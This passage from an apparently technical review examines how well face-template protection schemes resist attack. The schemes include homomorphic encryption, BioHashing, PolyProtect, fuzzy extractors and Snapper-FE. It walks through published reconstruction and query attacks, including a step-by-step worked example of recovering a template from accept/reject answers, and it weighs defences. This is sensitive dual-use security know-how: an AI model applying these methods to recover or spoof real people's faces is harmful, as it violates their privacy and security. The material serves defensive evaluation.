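Homomorphic encryption does worst because an attacker with the key can decrypt the template. The first row therefore shows the success rate without protection, not the strength of the cipher. BioHashing does only slightly better on LFW, as the 0.80 similarity would suggest. MLP-Hash destroys more information, and it lowers the success rate most on AgeDB, where the system accepts fewer rebuilt faces even from decrypted templates.

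The attack's decoder works for only one set of secrets, so if each person has a separate key, a thief must train a new decoder for each victim. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel point out that search methods could avoid this because they need no training. For BioHashing, the thief could also convert each code into an approximate template, as described above, and use one ordinary decoder for all of them.

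#### Shuffled templates

PE-MIU is a simpler method designed to hide traits such as sex. It cuts the template into blocks and shuffles them in an order set by a random seed. In *Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection*, Osorio-Roig, Gerlitz and colleagues (2023) fed the shuffled templates of 2,942 people into a decoder trained on unshuffled ones. The attacker did not have the seed and did not try to undo the shuffling.

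At an FMR of 0.1%, the system accepted about 0.1% of the faces rebuilt from templates shuffled in 32 blocks, which is no higher than the rate for random strangers. With four blocks, it accepted 19% for ArcFace and 24% for ElasticFace. Four blocks have only 24 possible orders, and seven of these move at most two blocks. When only two of eight blocks had swapped places, the system accepted 98% for ElasticFace.

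These figures probably understate the risk for large blocks, since a thief could try all 24 orders of four blocks. With 32 blocks there are about 10³⁵ orders, far too many to try. A thief who has the seed can put the blocks back in order. Osorio-Roig and colleagues expect such a thief to succeed almost every time, but they did not test this.

#### A better solver for PolyProtect

PolyProtect's designers argued that nobody can invert it, because 103 equations can't determine 512 unknown numbers. This counting argument has the same gap as the earlier one, because the thief needs only a vector that is close enough. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, looked for such vectors with two solvers. The older one minimized the straight-line distance between the stolen code and the code of its guess. The new one minimized the angle between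 them, which is what a recognition system checks, and was clearly more successful.

Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues then looked for keys that resist the new solver. For each person, they drew a random key, attacked the resulting code and drew another key if the attack succeeded by even a very lenient standard. The table gives the ranges over two recognition networks and three sets of photographs at an FMR of 0.1%. They counted an inversion as successful if the recovered vector matched the original template, and did not rebuild any face images.

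| Keys | Shared numbers between groups | Successful inversions | Real users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 68.5–96.3% | 0.3–3.3% |
| Random | 3 | 97.9–100% | 0.1–1.1% |
| Selected | 0 | 0–3.4% | 5.9–20.3% |
| Selected | 3 | 0.4–4.4% | 0.9–8.5% |

Selected keys with three shared numbers look like the best compromise, but finding one took an average of 25 to 30 minutes per person. At that rate, a company with 2,000 employees would need five or six weeks on one machine. Rejection rates were highest for near-infrared pictures of drivers in a car and much lower for studio portraits.

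The researchers chose keys on which one particular solver had failed, then obtained the low inversion rates by running the same solver from new starting points. Changing the distance measure made such a difference with PolyProtect that it suggests another attack could do better here.

#### Other tests

Zhong and colleagues trained a diffusion model to generate faces from protected templates. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the system accepted 98.8% of the faces generated from plain templates, 73.8% from PolyProtect, 27.6% from MLP-Hash and 0.1% from their own scheme, SlerpFace. Two other attacks they tried succeeded only 17% and 7% of the time on plain templates, so their failure against protected templates is weak evidence that the protection works. The ranking of PolyProtect and MLP-Hash is also unsettled, because PolyProtect resisted Han and colleagues' mapping better than MLP-Hash did,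 although Han and colleagues used one MLP-Hash key for everybody.

### Is full disclosure a fair test?

Full disclosure assumes that the thief already has the secret. Any encrypted database would fail the same test, yet encryption is still useful. If the operator stores the secret apart from the templates, a thief has to break in twice. The evidence supports this defence, since neither a homomorphically encrypted template nor a BioHashing code reveals anything useful without its key. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel don't dispute this, and conclude that operators must guard the keys.

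Systems differ in how well they separate the secret from the codes. A thief who steals a database that stores the codes and keys together gets both. Even with separate storage, a machine that applies Anna's key to her new embedding briefly holds the key and the embedding in memory. Anna could carry the key on a card, which solves the storage problem, but the card could just as easily hold her template. Homomorphic encryption has an advantage here because the matching server never needs the secret key.

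Some operators can't promise to keep any secret. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, working on face recognition for distributing humanitarian aid, rejected homomorphic encryption partly because nobody could guarantee the safety of the decryption key where the aid is distributed. Full disclosure is a realistic case for such operators. It also matters for ordinary operators, because a thief can keep an encrypted copy for years in the hope that the key leaks, and Anna will still have roughly the same face.

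The table shows what a thief can still get under each method. The success rates are for an FMR of 0.1%, and the face images in the right-hand column come from ArcFace templates on LFW.

| Protection | Only the database leaks | The secret leaks too |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest | Unreadable data | The full template |
| Template on the user's device | No central database exists | The template of that one user |
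| Homomorphic encryption | Unreadable data | The template, with 96% of rebuilt faces accepted |
| Multiparty computation | Random numbers from any one server | The full template, once the thief has every share |
| BioHashing | Nothing about the face, if the key is random | 93% of rebuilt faces accepted |
| MLP-Hash | Probably little, if each person has a separate key | 78% of rebuilt faces accepted |
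| PolyProtect | Little in most tests with separate keys | 69–100% of vectors recovered with random keys, 0–4% with selected keys |
| SlerpFace | Little in most tests | No independent test |
| PE-MIU | 0.1–24% of rebuilt faces accepted, depending on block size | The full template |

All these entries assume that the thief uses only what he copied. An attacker who can also query the running system may not need the key. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) applies such an attack to templates under fully homomorphic encryption.

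## Can a protected template be recovered by querying the system?

An encrypted comparison has to give the same answer as an unencrypted one, or the system would stop recognizing Anna. Every answer depends on her template, so it reveals a little about it. An attacker who can submit enough faces or vectors under her name can calculate the template from the answers without decrypting anything. The number of attempts he needs depends mainly on whether the system returns a similarity score or only a yes or no.

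### Recovering a template from scores

Suppose templates had only two numbers and Anna's were (0.60, 0.80). The attacker doesn't know them, so he writes the template as (x, y). He submits the vector (0.80, 0.60), and the system returns a similarity of 0.96. Both vectors have length one, so the similarity is a plain sum of products:

0.80x + 0.60y = 0.96

Two vectors of length one satisfy this equation, (0.60, 0.80) and (0.936, 0.352), which lie at equal angles on either side of the one he submitted. He then submits (0.60, −0.80) and gets a score of −0.28:

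0.60x − 0.80y = −0.28

Multiplying the first equation by 0.8 and the second by 0.6, then adding them, gives x = 0.60 and therefore y = 0.80. The second attempt failed badly, but its score was as useful as the first one. The second vector only has to point along a different line from the first. If he had submitted (−0.80, −0.60), he would have learned nothing new from the score of −0.96.

For a template of 512 numbers, 512 scores against independent vectors give 512 linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. If the system returns squared distances, each equation also contains the template's unknown squared length. Subtracting one equation from all the others removes this unknown but requires one extra attempt.

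In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, posted in January 2026, Eliron Rahimi, Margarita Osadchy and Orr Dunkelman tried to recover homomorphically encrypted templates of 300 people from LFW by querying the system. From 513 distances, they recovered ArcFace and FaceNet templates almost exactly. Recovery from 512 cosine scores left a small error because the older encrypted system that returned them was slightly noisy. They also tried hill climbing, which changes a vector at random and keeps the changes that raise the score. Even after 4,000 attempts, its error was about a quarter to a third of the matching threshold.

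Attackers often need far fewer scores, because templates of real faces vary much more in some directions than in others. Tan, Zhou and Li (2021) exploited this in *The Many-faced God*, after seeing a self-service machine at a Chinese border agency display similarity scores with 16 digits. They attacked a version of FaceNet with templates of 128 numbers. They recovered each template up to rounding error from 128 scores, and 20 scores always gave them a vector that the system accepted. Two scores were enough 40% of the time. They set the threshold to match the network's published accuracy and didn't state its false match rate, so attacking a stricter system might take more scores.

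In an October follow-up, *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) submitted vectors along the directions in which templates vary most. About 50 scores were enough to recover a template of 512 numbers with an error below 1%. This can work only if nearly all the variation lies in about 50 directions, which isn't true of every network. Kim and colleagues also examined a recent ArcFace network in their 2026 study of Amazon's service. The part of a template that lay in the best 100 directions had an average similarity of only 0.64 to the whole template. More than 97% of these partial templates would still pass at an FMR of one in a million, so 100 scores can be enough to gain access without revealing the exact template.

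### Recovering a template from yes or no

Newer encrypted systems also compare the score with the threshold under encryption and return only the decision to accept or reject. The January paper's main result is an attack on these systems. If a system accepts every vector within a distance T of Anna's template, the accepted vectors fill a ball centred on her template. The attacker finds points on the ball's surface and calculates the centre from them.

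In two dimensions the ball is a disc. With Anna's template at (0.60, 0.80) and T = 1, the attack could go like this:

1. The attacker submits the embeddings of strangers' faces until the system accepts one, say (0.60, 0.00).
2. He moves a distance of 2T to the right, to (2.60, 0.00). This can't be inside the disc, because his starting point was at most T from the centre.
3. He submits the midpoint, (1.60, 0.00), and the system rejects it. It accepts the next midpoint, (1.10, 0.00), so the edge lies between these two. Each further answer halves the gap, and he closes in on (1.20, 0.00).
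4. He repeats this to the left and upwards, and finds the edge at (0.00, 0.00) and (0.60, 1.80).
5. Only one point is equally far from all three edge points. That point is (0.60, 0.80), Anna's template.

The real attack uses random directions and needs d + 1 edge points for a template of d numbers. If the attacker halves each gap P times, the expected number of attempts is

1/FMR + P(d + 1)

The first term is the average number of strangers he must try before one matches. For d = 512, an FMR of 0.001 and P = 20, the formula gives 1,000 + 20 × 513 = 11,260 attempts. Twenty halvings locate each edge point to within about two millionths of T. At an FMR of one in a million, the first term alone is a million. However, an attacker who has a photograph of Anna and can run the network can skip the search for a match.

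The system would let the attacker in after the first step. He uses the other 10,260 attempts to recover her template, which gives him an idea of what she looks like and a way to find her in other databases.

With this method, the three researchers recovered the templates with an error below 0.0001, compared with thresholds of about 1 to 1.4. They also tried a seemingly simpler way to find the centre, averaging all the strangers' embeddings that the system accepted. With the same number of attempts, the error was about a third of the threshold, because real faces aren't spread evenly around Anna's template.

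If the system uses cosine similarity, the accepted vectors form a cone around the template instead of a ball. Each vector on the edge has a similarity to the template of exactly the threshold T, which gives one linear equation, so 512 edge vectors are enough to solve for the template. In the October study, Rahimi and colleagues tested both kinds of system on LFW and CelebA, and the error was below 1% of the threshold for 97.6% to 100% of the templates.

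The January study turned the recovered templates into faces using Vendrow and Vendrow's method, which searches StyleGAN's outputs. The table shows how often systems accepted these faces at an FMR of 0.1%.

| Comparison | From ArcFace templates | From FaceNet templates |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled photo, same network | 99% | 100% |
| Another photo, same network | 77.3% | 95% |
| Enrolled photo, the other network | 69% | 48.6% |
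| Another photo, the other network | 55% | 33.6% |

The paper's headline figure, that the faces pass more than 98% of the time, applies only to the first row, where the attacker returns to the system he queried. The last row is a better guide to what would happen at a different company that enrolled Anna with another photograph.

The researchers calculated the yes-or-no answers without encryption instead of running the encrypted comparison. This is a fair substitute, since encryption should barely change the decisions. Their claim that the attack works against any protection that preserves recognition accuracy is less certain. BioHashing and similar transforms replace the original similarity score with a different one, so the accepted vectors may not form an exact ball or cone. Neither study tested such a transform.

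In October, Rahimi and colleagues reduced the number of yes-or-no attempts from about 10,000 to about 2,000 by replacing the equation solver with a diffusion model that generates a face whose embedding fits the edge points found so far. Most vectors that fit a few edge points don't correspond to any face, and the generator rules these out. This version needs white-box access to the recognition network.

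### Submitting pictures instead of vectors

A customer of a face recognition service can upload pictures but not vectors, but he can still set up the equations if he knows the embedding of each picture. If he can't run the service's network, he can estimate the embeddings with a different one, with some error. Tan and colleagues tried this by using one version of FaceNet to attack another. The error was smallest with 34 pictures and grew as they added more, probably because the mismatch between the networks then affected the solution more. Their best average error was within the threshold, but the faces they rebuilt from these vectors didn't look like the victims.

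Kim, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Scores Tell Everything about Bob*, dealt with the mismatch by generating 100 faces whose embeddings are nearly at right angles to one another. Each score then measures something new, and small errors in the scores cause only small errors in the solution. An attacker can use the same 100 faces against everyone. Earlier trial-and-error attacks needed more than 50,000 scores. The new attack succeeded more than 20% of the time against Amazon's face comparison service and more than 96% of the time against CosFace, an openly available network. The team also attacked two other commercial services, Face++ and Kairos.

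The attack rarely worked at strict thresholds. When Kim and colleagues repeated it on Amazon's service in 2026, its success rate fell from 21% at the default setting to 0.3% at the setting recommended for law enforcement. They made three improvements:

- They chose the 100 faces along the directions in which real embeddings vary most.
- They had Amazon's service compare the 100 faces with one another, which showed how its scores differed from those of their own network.
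- They trained a more accurate decoder to turn the estimated template into a picture.

The table gives the success rates on LFW at three confidence thresholds.

| Attack with 100 scores per person | 80 (default) | 90 | 99 (law enforcement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 attack, repeated | 21.1% | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| With better-chosen faces and corrected scores | 99.7% | 98.2% | 56.1% |
| With the new decoder as well | 99.9% | 99.8% | 92.8% |

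The attacker compares the 100 faces with one another only once. After that, he pays about 10 US cents in fees per victim. The finished pictures don't look like the victims, so he gains access without learning what Anna looks like.

*Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no second recognition network. The method represents each picture as an average face plus a weighted mixture of 1,024 eigenfaces, which are the patterns that account for most of the variation between face photographs. At each step, the program chooses a small random change to the weights, submits one picture with that change and one with its opposite, and adjusts the weights towards the picture that scores higher. After about 20,000 steps, which use about 40,000 scores, it produces a colour picture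 of the target.

They attacked ArcFace and FaceNet, not a commercial service. When they replaced one photograph in each matching LFW pair with a face rebuilt from ArcFace scores, ArcFace still classified 99.8% of all pairs correctly, about as many as with real photographs. FaceNet classified 92.2% correctly, compared with 99.2% for real photographs. Guessing would give 50%. After 20,000 to 25,000 steps, the rebuilt face kept improving for ArcFace but not for FaceNet. The method needs too many scores to work against a service that limits queries. Kim and colleagues report that with only 100 scores, it and two similar attacks succeed at most about 1% of the time, even at an FMR of one in 10,000.

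### Limits on attempts

The yes-or-no attack needs thousands of attempts on one account. At Anna's door, 11,260 attempts, one every five seconds, would take nearly 16 hours, and someone would notice. A remote attacker would be faster unless the system slowed him down.

NIST, the US standards agency, requires services to limit failed password attempts. For biometric logins, a comment on the 2022 draft of NIST's guideline by BIO iTC, a technical group for biometric security, mentions a fixed wait of 30 seconds after ten consecutive attempts. If this were the only limit, it would add a little over nine hours to the attack.

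An attacker can also get around any limit on consecutive failures once he has found one vector that the system accepts, because resubmitting it whenever he nears the limit resets the count. The limit therefore hinders only his search for the first match, which takes about 1,000 attempts at an FMR of 0.1%. If he doesn't mind whose template he gets, he can also try one stranger's embedding on 1,000 accounts and expect about one match.

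Limiting all attempts on an account, including successful ones, works better. A cap of 50 a day would hardly ever affect Anna, but an attack that needs 11,260 attempts would take about 225 days. The version with 2,000 attempts would take 40 days, and an attack with 100 scores only two.

Rahimi and colleagues also suggest looking for sequences of attempts that close in on the edge of the accepted region. This requires a server that can read the submitted vectors. The server in De Micheli and colleagues' design can't read them or detect which attempts failed, so it can only count attempts.

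A sequence of queries also reveals less when the attacker chooses all his pictures in advance, as in the attacks with 100 scores. A service might instead notice that someone keeps submitting the same 100 faces under different people's names, although the attacker could vary them slightly.

### Hiding the scores

An attacker who sees only yes or no can't use the attacks that need scores, including the two on Amazon's service. Operators sometimes show scores to help on-site technicians find faults, as Tan and colleagues point out, but a customer at a door doesn't need them.

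Hiding only some of the digits in the scores does little to prevent recovery. When Tan and colleagues cut the scores to two decimal places, the average error after 60 attempts rose from 0.022 to 0.066, still far below the threshold of 1.28. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack* (2020) likewise finds that rounding doesn't stop an attack that evolves a face by trial and error.

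Adding random noise to the scores, or shifting the threshold slightly at each attempt, would make individual answers less reliable. Rahimi and colleagues propose both defences but don't test them. If the system draws new noise each time, an attacker can repeat an attempt and average the answers, so noise mainly increases the number of attempts needed. Noise also causes some wrong decisions about genuine users.

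The operator's own staff may still see the scores. Kim and colleagues warn about developers who can access a service's raw responses, so they also looked for networks that are harder to attack. They tried a network trained with a method from Kim and colleagues' 2025 work on attribute subspheres, which is meant to keep recognition accurate at tighter thresholds. At an FMR of one in a million, their attack succeeded 0.13% of the time against this network, compared with 33% to 89% against three ordinary networks. The protection probably comes from the network being different from the attacker's own, so an attacker with a copy of it might get around the protection.

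### Authenticated sensors and liveness checks

The yes-or-no attack requires a system that lets the attacker submit any vector. Many encrypted designs allow this, because the server receives the vector already encrypted and can't check whether it came from a face.

To prevent this, the server can accept only embeddings signed with a key locked inside a genuine terminal. The chip that holds the key should also compute the embedding, since otherwise malicious software on the terminal could get any vector signed. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, NIST's revised identity guidelines include requirements for detecting injection attacks. An attacker who takes full control of a terminal can still send whatever he likes. The January study explicitly assumes an attacker who controls the sensor or has access to the recognition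 network in it.

With a trustworthy terminal, the attacker can only show faces to the camera, so he loses the precision that the yes-or-no attack depends on. The attack needs to locate an edge point to within millionths. Even the new decoder of Kim and colleagues produces faces whose embeddings have an average similarity of 0.978 to the intended vector, which is an error of about 12 degrees. None of these studies attempted the yes-or-no attack with pictures.

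The attacks that use scores tolerate larger errors, so they might work through a camera, but the researchers tested them only with image files. Liveness detection would make it harder to show the camera 100 generated faces, but the system would benefit fully only if it withheld the score whenever the check failed.

Tan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get around the liveness check by recruiting people to stand in front of a machine that displays scores and claim to be the victim. Each of them would pass the liveness check but fail the comparison, and in the FaceNet test 20 such scores were enough to rebuild the face. The attacker would have to defeat the liveness check only once, when presenting the rebuilt face.

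## Can face templates be stored like hashed passwords?

When Anna logs in to a website, the site hashes the password she types and compares the result with the stored hash. Unlike encryption and the keyed transforms, hashing needs no secret key that a thief could also steal, so the protection holds even under full disclosure.

An ordinary hash doesn't work for faces, because a person's embedding differs slightly from day to day, and even a small difference changes the hash completely. Rounding the numbers before hashing them doesn't help much. If each of 512 numbers had a 95% chance of rounding to the same value on two different days, independently of the others, all 512 would agree about once in 250 billion attempts.

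### Generate and reproduce

Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, proposed a method that tolerates such differences. A fuzzy extractor derives the same secret from slightly different readings of one face. It has two steps:

- **Generate** takes the enrolment embedding and produces a random-looking secret and some helper data. The server stores the helper data and a hash of the secret, then deletes the embedding and the secret.
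- **Reproduce** takes a new embedding and the helper data. If the new embedding is close enough to the old one, it returns the same secret, and the server checks its hash.

The helper data can be public. Dodis and colleagues require that someone who knows it still can't distinguish the secret from a random string, except with a tiny probability.

Most fuzzy extractors use a code offset. Suppose a template is a single number between 0 and 100, and Anna's is 47. The system finds the nearest multiple of 10, which is 50, and stores the difference, 3, as helper data. It also stores a hash of 47. At the door, it adds 3 to the new reading, rounds the sum to the nearest multiple of 10, and subtracts 3.

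| Face at the door | Reading | After adding 3 | Rounded | After subtracting 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna the next morning | 44 | 47 | 50 | 47 | accept |
| Ben | 61 | 64 | 60 | 57 | reject |

The system recovers 47 from any reading less than 5 away. However, the helper data reveals that Anna's number ends in 7, which leaves ten candidates out of a hundred. Using multiples of 20 would double the tolerance but leave only five candidates.

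For noisy biometrics, this loss can exceed the randomness in the biometric itself. Simhadri, Steel and Fuller's *Cryptographic Authentication from the Iris* considers an iris code of 2,048 bits, about 10% of which change between readings even under controlled conditions. By the standard analysis, helper data that corrects this many errors could leak more than 800 bits, but researchers estimate that an iris contains only 249 bits of randomness. The analysis therefore can't guarantee that anything stays secret.

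### Why helper data leaks

In *Model Inversion Attacks Meet Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025) examine whether fuzzy extractors protect real face templates. They point out that the usual definition requires the helper data to hide the secret but doesn't require the secret to hide the face, so a scheme could use a rounded template as the secret. They therefore consider only schemes that put the secret through a one-way hash.

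One of these is Facial-FE, which Zhang, Cui and Yu published in 2021. It applies the code offset to blocks of the template, with a lattice in place of the multiples of 10. A lattice is a regular arrangement of points in several dimensions, and each point's cell is the region closer to it than to any other point. Facial-FE can use the 8-dimensional E8 lattice or the 24-dimensional Leech lattice. Both pack their points very densely, so the cells tolerate errors of similar size in every direction. Zhang, Cui and Yu claimed security only for a setting at which the system rejects the right person 70% of the time.

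The helper data leaks because faces don't fit neatly into the cells. Anna's helper value moves her enrolment reading exactly onto a lattice point, so her other photographs land around that point and mostly round to it. The same helper value can move someone else's photographs to the edge of a cell, where they round to different points. A thief with several photographs of each candidate can use this to rule people out. With Anna's helper value of 3:

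| Candidate | Two readings | After adding 3 | Rounded | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 47, 44 | 50, 47 | 50, 50 | still possible |
| Ben | 61, 64 | 64, 67 | 60, 70 | ruled out |
| Carla | 78, 75 | 81, 78 | 80, 80 | still possible |

Prabhakar and colleagues measured this leak on CelebA, which contains about 10,000 people, using min-entropy, which is *k* bits if the most likely guess has a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. Ruling people out reduced the min-entropy of the attacker's guesses from 3.62 to 0.024 bits with E8 and from 4.98 to 0.06 bits with the Leech lattice. The probability of the most likely guess therefore rose from about 8% to 98% with E8, and from about 3% to 96% with Leech. These figures are averages over only ten enrolments, all of people in the attacker's own collection, and they measure how certain the attacker becomes, not how often he is right. Prabhakar and colleagues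 present them as evidence of a leak, not as a complete attack.

Choosing the lattice point at random doesn't stop the leak. If the system picks 20 instead of 50 for Anna, the helper value is 20 − 47 = −27. The thief rounds this to −30, and the remainder is 3 again.

#### Enrolling more than once

Prabhakar and colleagues also tested a scheme that draws a new random lattice for each enrolment. It adds the template to a random lattice point and stores the sum, along with a hash of the numbers that define the point. To make this fast enough, they shortened the templates to 180 numbers. A thief who steals a record gets 180 equations with 240 unknowns, 180 for the template and 60 for the lattice point. Eliminating the 60 leaves 120 equations for the template's 180 numbers, which is too few to solve for them.

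For each template, the team enrolled the same photograph twice. The two records gave 240 equations, from which the team recovered all 1,000 test templates exactly. Re-enrolling Anna at the door would use a new photograph, which would introduce errors into the equations, so the result doesn't show that this would be equally dangerous. An earlier version of the paper proposed the same construction, called L2FE-Hash, as a secure solution.

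Repeated enrolment also defeated IronMask, another scheme that stores public data for correcting errors. Zhu and Wang (2025) report in *Hypersphere Secure Sketch Revisited* that they recovered an ArcFace template from three protected copies in about 4.8 days on one laptop. With two copies, the attack would take about 621 days, but an attacker can divide the work among many machines. Zhu and Wang suggest adding noise and a salt, which would raise the number of steps the attack needs to around 2⁶³.

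Dodis and colleagues had explicitly left repeated enrolment out of their model. *Reusable Fuzzy Extractors for Low-Entropy Distributions* (Canetti, Fuller and colleagues, 2016) presents a scheme for people who enrol with several unrelated organizations. The scheme hashes many random subsets of the biometric and uses each hash to lock a copy of the same key. A new reading recovers the key if at least one subset contains no errors. The scheme stores no offset, but it is secure only if the subsets are hard to guess.

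### The PIPE attack

To test whether the leak matters in practice, Prabhakar and colleagues built an attack called PIPE. The attacker needs only black-box access to the recognition network, and runs public photographs through the network and the protection scheme, then trains a model to rebuild the faces from the stored records and helper data. The attack succeeds if the rebuilt face's unprotected embedding matches that of the enrolled photograph at a threshold with a false match rate of roughly 1%.

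The table gives the success rates for FaceNet templates on CelebA. George and colleagues also used Bob, an older decoder designed for plain templates, in their tests.

| What the system stores | PIPE | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Plain template | 100% | 99.8% |
| Facial-FE, E8 lattice | 99.8% | 81.8% |
| Facial-FE, Leech lattice | 65.1% | 19.3% |
| Facial-FE, Leech lattice with a random point | 66.5% | 0.8% |
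| Snapper-FE | 0.4% | 0.5% |

PIPE's lowest success rate against any version of Facial-FE was 61.4% across three collections of photographs. Its success rate against the Leech versions was still rising with more training, so these figures may understate the risk. An attack designed for the scheme succeeds two times in three against the version with a random point, which would have looked safe from Bob's 0.8% success rate alone.

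### Snapper-FE

Snapper-FE is Prabhakar and colleagues' own proposal. It stores no offset at all:

1. The system converts the template to 504 numbers and cuts them into 21 blocks of 24.
2. It moves each block to the nearest point of the Leech lattice.
3. It hashes each lattice point to 32 bits, using a separate random key for each block, and stores the 21 hashes and the 21 keys.
4. At the door, it repeats these steps on the new embedding with the stored keys. It accepts the person if at least 4 of the 21 hashes match.

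The keys are the only helper data. The system draws them at random without using the face, so on their own they reveal nothing about it.

The drawback is that the system no longer corrects errors within a block. In the one-dimensional example, Anna's enrolment reading of 47 rounds to 50, but the next morning's 44 rounds to 40, so that block doesn't match. The code offset would have corrected the difference. Snapper-FE tolerates the mismatch only because it allows 17 of the 21 blocks to fail.

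PIPE did no better than guessing against this scheme, even with more training. Snapper-FE accepted 3.6% to 4.0% of PIPE's faces and 4.1% to 4.4% of random guesses.

| Test | True match rate | False match rate |
|---|---|---|
| LFW, plain templates | 94.5% | 1.2% |
| LFW, Snapper-FE | 89.4% | 5.4% |
| CelebA, Snapper-FE, one photo at the door | 85.1% | 4.6% |
| CelebA, Snapper-FE, majority vote over 25 photos | 93.4% | 1.3% |

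On the hardest of the three collections, Snapper-FE accepted the right person only 67.1% of the time. Its false match rate is also too high for identification. If Anna's office searched the records of 500 employees with a false match rate of 5.4%, each search would return about 27 wrong people.

Majority voting brings the error rates close to those of plain templates, but the test probably overstates the benefit. It used the 1,000 people with the most photographs in CelebA, and those photographs were taken on different occasions. A camera at a door would take 25 pictures within a second or two, in nearly the same light and pose, so the pictures would tend to produce the same errors. A system with plain templates could also use voting to improve its accuracy.

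Some services do need identification, such as shops where customers pay by face without presenting a card. In *Scalable Secure Biometric Authentication without Auxiliary Identifiers* (2026), Bienstock, Escudero and their colleagues at JPMorganChase write that existing systems of this kind either protect poorly against a breach or need too much computing power. They propose a system with provable guarantees against breaches.

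### Does the security proof apply to real faces?

Prabhakar and colleagues prove that Snapper-FE's stored hashes look random to someone who has the keys, provided that each block is hard enough to guess. Let *h* be the min-entropy of a block's lattice point when the earlier blocks are known, ℓ′ the length of the hash in bits, and ε the permitted deviation from randomness in each block. The proof requires

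h ≥ ℓ′ + 2 log₂(1/ε) − 2

The hashes have 32 bits. If ε is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, each block needs at least 32 + 40 − 2 = 70 bits, and the 21 blocks together would need 1,470 bits. Prabhakar and colleagues leave measuring *h* for real faces to future work.

33 bits are enough to give everyone alive a different number, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Simhadri and colleagues point out that the estimate of 249 bits for irises describes the randomness in how a new iris forms, but anyone who knows that the iris belongs to a living person has at most 33 bits to guess.

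The same limit applies to Anna's identity. A thief with a labelled photograph of every living person could test each one against her record. However the record is stored, he would need at most one test per person.

But the 33 bits don't by themselves disprove the 70-bit assumption, because *h* counts lattice points, not people. Anna's photographs differ, so the same block can fall on different lattice points on different days. This variation adds entropy, but too much of it would prevent the system from recognizing her.

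Published estimates of the entropy of a whole face range from 2.6 to 55 bits, according to *How Unique Is a Face* (2021), partly because researchers use different measures. The number of distinguishable faces also depends on the threshold. *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models* (2023) estimated how many different people StyleGAN3 can generate when ArcFace compares the faces. The upper bound is 1.43 million at a false match rate of 0.1%, 17,960 at 1% and 562 at 10%, or about 20, 14 and 9 bits. Some real faces can't be told apart at any useful threshold, since about 1% of people have an identical twin (*Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, 2023).

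Snapper-FE's own false match rate limits *h* more directly. Prabhakar and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it uses only their published figures. Two strangers match on 4 or more of the 21 blocks in at least 4% of comparisons. Strangers therefore share an average of at least 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 blocks, so the average block matches at least 0.16 / 21 = 0.76% of the time. A block can match that often only if a thief could guess at least one of its lattice points with a probability of 0.76% or more. So *h* is at most about 7 bits, but the proof needs 70.

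With 7 bits, the proof guarantees nothing about how random the hashes look. A second theorem limits the chance that a thief who makes *Q* guesses finds a vector close to Anna's template. It doesn't need 70 bits, but the limit includes the term *Q* × 2⁻ʰ. When *h* is 7, this term reaches 1 after 128 guesses, and the theorem then guarantees no protection. The mathematics may be correct, but the settings that Prabhakar and colleagues tested don't meet its condition. The evidence for Snapper-FE's security is therefore experimental, like that for SlerpFace or PolyProtect.

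They suggest ways to raise the entropy, such as adding another biometric, retraining the recognition network or hashing several blocks together. Hashing blocks together makes each hash harder to guess, but Anna's new photograph must then match in all of those blocks.

### Guessing faces offline

Even a perfect fuzzy extractor can't prevent offline guessing. The server must be able to check a face using what it stores, so a thief who has the record, the keys and a way to run the recognition network can check faces on his own computer. There, the server can't limit his attempts or detect the failures. At a false match rate of 4%, he should expect to find an accepted face after trying about 25 photographs of random people.

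Majority voting doesn't make the stored record harder to guess, because the thief can test photographs against it one at a time. If he finds one that is accepted and can inject images behind the camera, he can submit that photograph 25 times and win the vote.

Simhadri and colleagues criticize earlier work on irises for overlooking this limit. One team claimed a key strength of 140 bits but also reported that a random iris would succeed with probability 2⁻⁴⁴, so the system had at most 44 bits of security. By the same reasoning, a false match rate of 4% gives less than 5 bits, and a rate of one in a million gives 20. Simhadri and colleagues put the entropy of passwords at about 22 bits.

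Finding a match in a much stricter system would thus be about as hard as guessing a typical password, but Anna can't change her face to make it harder to guess. Each guess would also be quick to check, since Prabhakar and colleagues report about 0.9 milliseconds per check for Snapper-FE. At that speed, a thief who had already computed the embeddings of a million public photographs could test them all against Anna's record in 15 minutes.

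### Impersonation and recovering the person's own face

Prabhakar and colleagues distinguish impersonation from loss of privacy. A stranger's photograph that matches four blocks may open the door, but it doesn't show what Anna looks like. Their theorems concern only recovering a vector close to her template, and they write that the false match rate doesn't directly translate into a privacy risk. The attack results fit this distinction. Snapper-FE accepted up to 4.0% of PIPE's faces, but at most 1.1% had a plain embedding close to the original.

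The distinction holds for a single lucky match, but less well for a thief who tests many faces. Snapper-FE stores a separate hash for each block, so he can see which blocks match. At a match rate of 0.76%, a collection of 10,000 faces would produce about 76 matches for an average block, though far fewer if Anna's lattice point in that block is rare. Each match reveals the lattice point nearest to that part of her template. With enough blocks, he could assemble an approximate template and give it to a decoder. Prabhakar and colleagues tried four attacks, but none of them searches block by block, so their results don't show how good the resulting face would be.

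Linkage also still works, at least for a short list of suspects. On LFW, the right person's photograph would match 89.4% of the time and a stranger's 5.4%. An attacker with many photographs of each suspect can make the result more reliable by taking a majority vote across them.

### Making each guess expensive

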